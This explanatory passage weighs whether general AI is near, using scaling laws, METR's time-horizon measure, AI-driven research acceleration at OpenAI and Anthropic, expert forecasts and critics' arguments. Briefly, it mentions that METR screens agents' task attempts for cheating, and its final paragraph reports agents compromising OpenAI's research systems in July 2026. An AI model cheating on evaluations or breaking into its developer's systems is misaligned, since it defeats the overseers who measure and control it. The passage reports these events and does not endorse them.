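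Guerzhoy applies the same idea to intractability. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either P equals NP or an extraordinarily unlikely event happened here. He finds the second option hard to believe, but it is not absurd, because people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence arose, however rare such planets are. His argument also does not rule out a process that is tractable in theory but needs enormous resources.

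The existence of people shows that general intelligence is possible, but not how to build AGI, what it would cost or when it might arrive. The Sun likewise showed that nuclear fusion can release energy, but physicists still had to work out how it happens, and engineers could not copy a star to build a power station. Evolution took billions of years and a whole planet to produce human intelligence, and there is no guarantee that engineers can build AGI with less time and fewer resources.

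## The argument that general AI is near

If nothing rules AGI out, the date depends on how fast engineers are progressing and how much they still have to do. People who expect AGI within a few years usually argue like this:

1. AI systems have become steadily more capable as developers have given them more computing power, more data and better training.
2. That improvement will continue for at least a few more years.
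3. More of the same will supply the abilities that current systems lack.
4. So AGI is near.

Few people now dispute the first premise. The second depends on money, chips and electricity as well as on research. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because someone can expect AI to improve rapidly at programming and still doubt that this will lead to a machine that can master a new job or load a washing machine.

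### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models predict text better, along a smooth curve, as developers increase the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known version in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

- L is the "loss", the model's average error in predicting the next token.
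- N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- 1.69 is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable.

Hoffmann's group trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion adjustable numbers (N) on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is avoidable. Increasing both N and D tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computing, because the work grows with N × D. The loss then falls to about 1.81, which halves the avoidable part. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase in computing.

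Scaling laws let companies estimate in advance how much better a larger model would predict text, which gave them the confidence to spend huge sums. But nobody has a formula for how low the prediction error, called the loss, must be before a model can run a project or notice its own mistakes. A small drop in the loss might come from better guesses about punctuation or from following a proof more accurately.

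Since 2024 much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Epoch AI found signs that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check answers automatically. A test that gave models no outside tools showed no such acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Progress may therefore be slower in fields where answers are harder to check.

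### Measuring ability in hours

Models saturate most benchmarks within a few years, so a score on any one of them can't reveal a long trend. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that can keep rising as long as someone can supply longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

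1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It gives the same task to an AI agent six times.
3. A program scores the attempts, and staff check suspicious ones for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length of task at which the agent's predicted success is 50%.

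The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β (beta) is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 90% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 9% chance of completing a 270-hour task.

A horizon of 27 hours measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

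Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

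### Extending the trend

If the trend continues, the time until the horizon reaches a chosen length is

months = 3.6 × log₂(chosen length ÷ 27 hours)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

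Counting from November 2026, the trend reaches a working month by about September 2027 and a working year by autumn 2028 if the faster pace holds. At the slower, older pace, it reaches them in mid-2028 and mid-2030. Simon and Minsky had no such measured trend when they made their forecasts.

The dates depend more on how fast the time horizons double than on how long they are now. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the dates by about four months.

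Small changes in pace add up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working year in 17 months instead of 22. If each took 10% more, it would take 29 months. A main author of the time horizon paper, in a list of its limitations published by METR (2026), notes that changing one setting in a well-known forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The setting controls how the difficulty of each doubling changes, and researchers have little data for choosing the right value.

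A tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That helps explain some of the earlier rise in time horizons, but not the recent progress of the best models, which passed 30 minutes long ago.

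### What a year-long horizon would leave out

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share the graph of time horizons and suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. A long time horizon alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

An employer wouldn't hand important work to an agent that fails half the time. On the curve above, with a 27-hour horizon and β set to 1, an agent reaches 98% success only on tasks of about 33 minutes. METR can't measure 98% reliability directly, because it would need several hundred varied tasks of each length and almost no scoring errors. METR has found that the 80% horizon rises at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, so reliability on its tasks is improving too.

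The evidence is also thinnest for long tasks, which matter most for the forecast. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the other 26 (METR, 2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but paying experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

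Most of the tasks involve software, and horizons elsewhere can be far shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method, with less reliable data, to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. It found exponential trends there too, but the horizons for screen-based computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The METR author estimates that one 2025 model has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

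If a skill is 40 to 100 times behind but also doubles every 3.6 months, it trails by only 19 to 24 months. Someone who expects AGI soon can accept that AI's skills are very uneven and still expect the weaker ones to catch up quickly. But nobody has shown that they will all improve at that pace. A computer can check millions of programs in a day, but a robot gets far fewer attempts at a physical task because its mistakes can break things.

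METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria for success. Most projects that last for months involve colleagues, changing aims and knowledge that nobody has written down. None of METR's tasks includes a continuing exchange with a person, so the tests wouldn't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project alone or only with regular advice from a manager.

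METR has begun testing judgement as well. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. These results are evidence against treating the 27-hour figure as a measure of general ability.

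### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Tasks that researchers give their agents are a useful comparison because nobody designed them for a test. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed such tasks without help.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The share of tasks that agents completed varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

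Fitting a rough curve like METR's to OpenAI's four overall figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is fast growth, doubling about every five months, but the October figure is only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the gap arises because the two organisations measure human time differently. METR's testers are new to each task, whereas someone who already knows a company's code can work much faster.

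In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is much weaker at real work than the forecasts assume. Naam calculates that at 80% success the horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Experts' greater speed might explain a tenfold gap, but not gaps this large. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

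A 50% horizon can grow quickly while an 80% horizon hardly moves, if agents succeed at more long tasks but still fail at a persistent share of short ones. Some of those failures may occur because researchers gave the agent an unclear or impossible task, though Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for this. Researchers may also assign harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to treat the 27-hour figure as the length of job that a company can safely delegate.

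### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also become steeper. If AI systems do part of the research, the next model arrives sooner and can do a larger share of the work, so the model after that arrives sooner still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), and Rodriguez explains it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

The part of the work that AI can't do limits the gain:

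speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

In this formula, f is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does half the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. If it does 90% of the work ten times faster, research goes 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did half the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because people would take as long as before to do the other half.

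For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic to try to measure the effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

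The central evidence was that Anthropic's own index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR put little weight on polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because the polls took little effort to answer and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check the most important reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than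 it is.

A small experiment supports the idea that better models speed up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with a single, easily measured task, and it compared only two AI models, so it can't show how fast people would have been without AI.

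OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people choose the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what the agents write. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required human intervention at least once.

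Running experiments faster helps less if the scarce skill is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. AI-driven acceleration is evidence for the second premise, that progress will continue, but whether progress becomes explosive depends on whether models acquire research taste.

### Forecasts and definitions

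The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast date can depend on the question asked. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some estimated when unaided machines could accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

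Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. People presumably pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation". The year before, a similar survey had put the date for all tasks at 2060, so the date researchers expected moved 13 years earlier in one year. The 2023 survey is now mainly useful as history, because it came before reasoning models and capable agents.

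Both of its questions also set a standard well above AGI, because no ordinary adult does everything better than every specialist.

Recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but often for narrower systems. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), summarises forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which produced the 2025 scenario AI 2027. The group distinguishes a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, from a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work.

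| Who | Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
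| The same group | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Eli Lifland, one of its members, had expected the Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030, and METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason he changed his forecast. That is a large revision to base on a report whose best evidence is secret. Mowshowitz also thinks some people are overreacting, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if no such system existed by the end of 2028.

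These forecasters are not independent of one another either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world and notes that even most people in it expect extreme dangers in a few years, not within months. Reactions to the same report from several people in one circle are weaker evidence than several separate studies would be.

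None of the forecasts for 2027 requires a robot that can do housework. An AI that automated all white-collar work would count as AGI if the term covers only mental tasks, but not if it covers everything an ordinary adult can do. Automating AI research would be an even narrower achievement, and it would bring AGI closer only if the automated researchers could solve the remaining problems.

### The view that new methods are needed

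Many researchers doubt the third premise. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey sampled 475 people, most of them academics. The question covered only current approaches and set no date, so respondents could still have expected a new method to produce AGI within a few years. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end and want new architectures.

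Yann LeCun is the best known of them, and in 2025 he left Meta to found a company that develops world models. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 were trained on. He wants networks to learn from video by predicting the important features of what comes next rather than every pixel.

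In 2022 LeCun thought no text-trained model would learn, for example, that pushing a table also moves the things on it, because nobody bothers to write that down. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. He had underestimated how much physical knowledge is implicit in text. But the robot tests of late 2026 support his view that picking up a cup requires something more than being able to describe what happens to it. That might be a new kind of network or only far more data from robots.

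Gary Marcus doubts that neural networks can reason reliably about cases unlike those in their training. He has long recommended combining them with explicit symbols and rules. In March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but progress since then has been very fast. His supporters can reply that much of this progress came from the kind of combination he recommended. Models now solve visual puzzles by writing Python programs and check proofs with Lean, and both tools follow explicit rules.

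That reply is partly right. Companies no longer rely on larger networks alone, so an argument against pure scaling doesn't refute a forecast based on everything they are doing. But this change also weakens Marcus's case for a long delay, because developers found a useful way to add rules without first redesigning the networks.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising critic. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often quote it, but Sutton thinks language models depend too heavily on human knowledge because they learn from what people have written and not from the results of their own actions. He wants agents that pursue goals and keep learning from experience.

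Developers can answer that they now use reinforcement learning too, and that a model learns from consequences when its program fails a test. This addresses half of Sutton's objection. But people still choose the problems, and the model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so an agent doesn't build up skill over years as a person does.

Recent history supports both sides of the dispute about the third premise. Until the spring of 2026, leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. Within six months they had almost perfect scores, without any known change to their basic design. So an ability can seem to need a new idea and then come from further training. Physical skill and lasting learning have improved much less. If they do need new ideas, automated researchers might find them quickly, but the dates from METR's trend don't include the time that would take.

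### What could slow the trend

Electricity is an obvious limit. Suppose that each year the computing used for the largest training runs quadruples and chips do 40% more work per unit of energy. The power needed for each run would then almost triple every year, unless developers let the runs take longer. Starting from 100 megawatts, it would pass 2,300 megawatts after three years, more than two large nuclear reactors produce. Companies can order chips much faster than they can build power stations and transmission lines, and chip factories also take years to build.

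Developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as quickly as they did at first, when it used only a small part of their computing power. If it began at 1% of the total, they could multiply it fiftyfold by moving existing chips to it. Once it uses half, doubling it again would take every chip, and from then on it can grow only as the total supply grows. The recent pace may therefore include a speedup that developers can't repeat.

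Progress also depends on money. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. OpenAI probably pays less than list price, and the price of a given ability tends to fall, but companies will keep paying for larger models only while they or their investors expect a return.

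These limits may not take effect soon. METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

Companies or governments could also slow development on purpose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued in two published essays for "pacing" the most advanced AI.

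Setting a limit requires a quantity to measure. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss in the scaling law. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, so on average the model was as uncertain as if choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity would track progress in pre-training, but reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

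OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that a partial limit would be hard to enforce. After agents compromised its research systems in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing used for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI tracked fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models.
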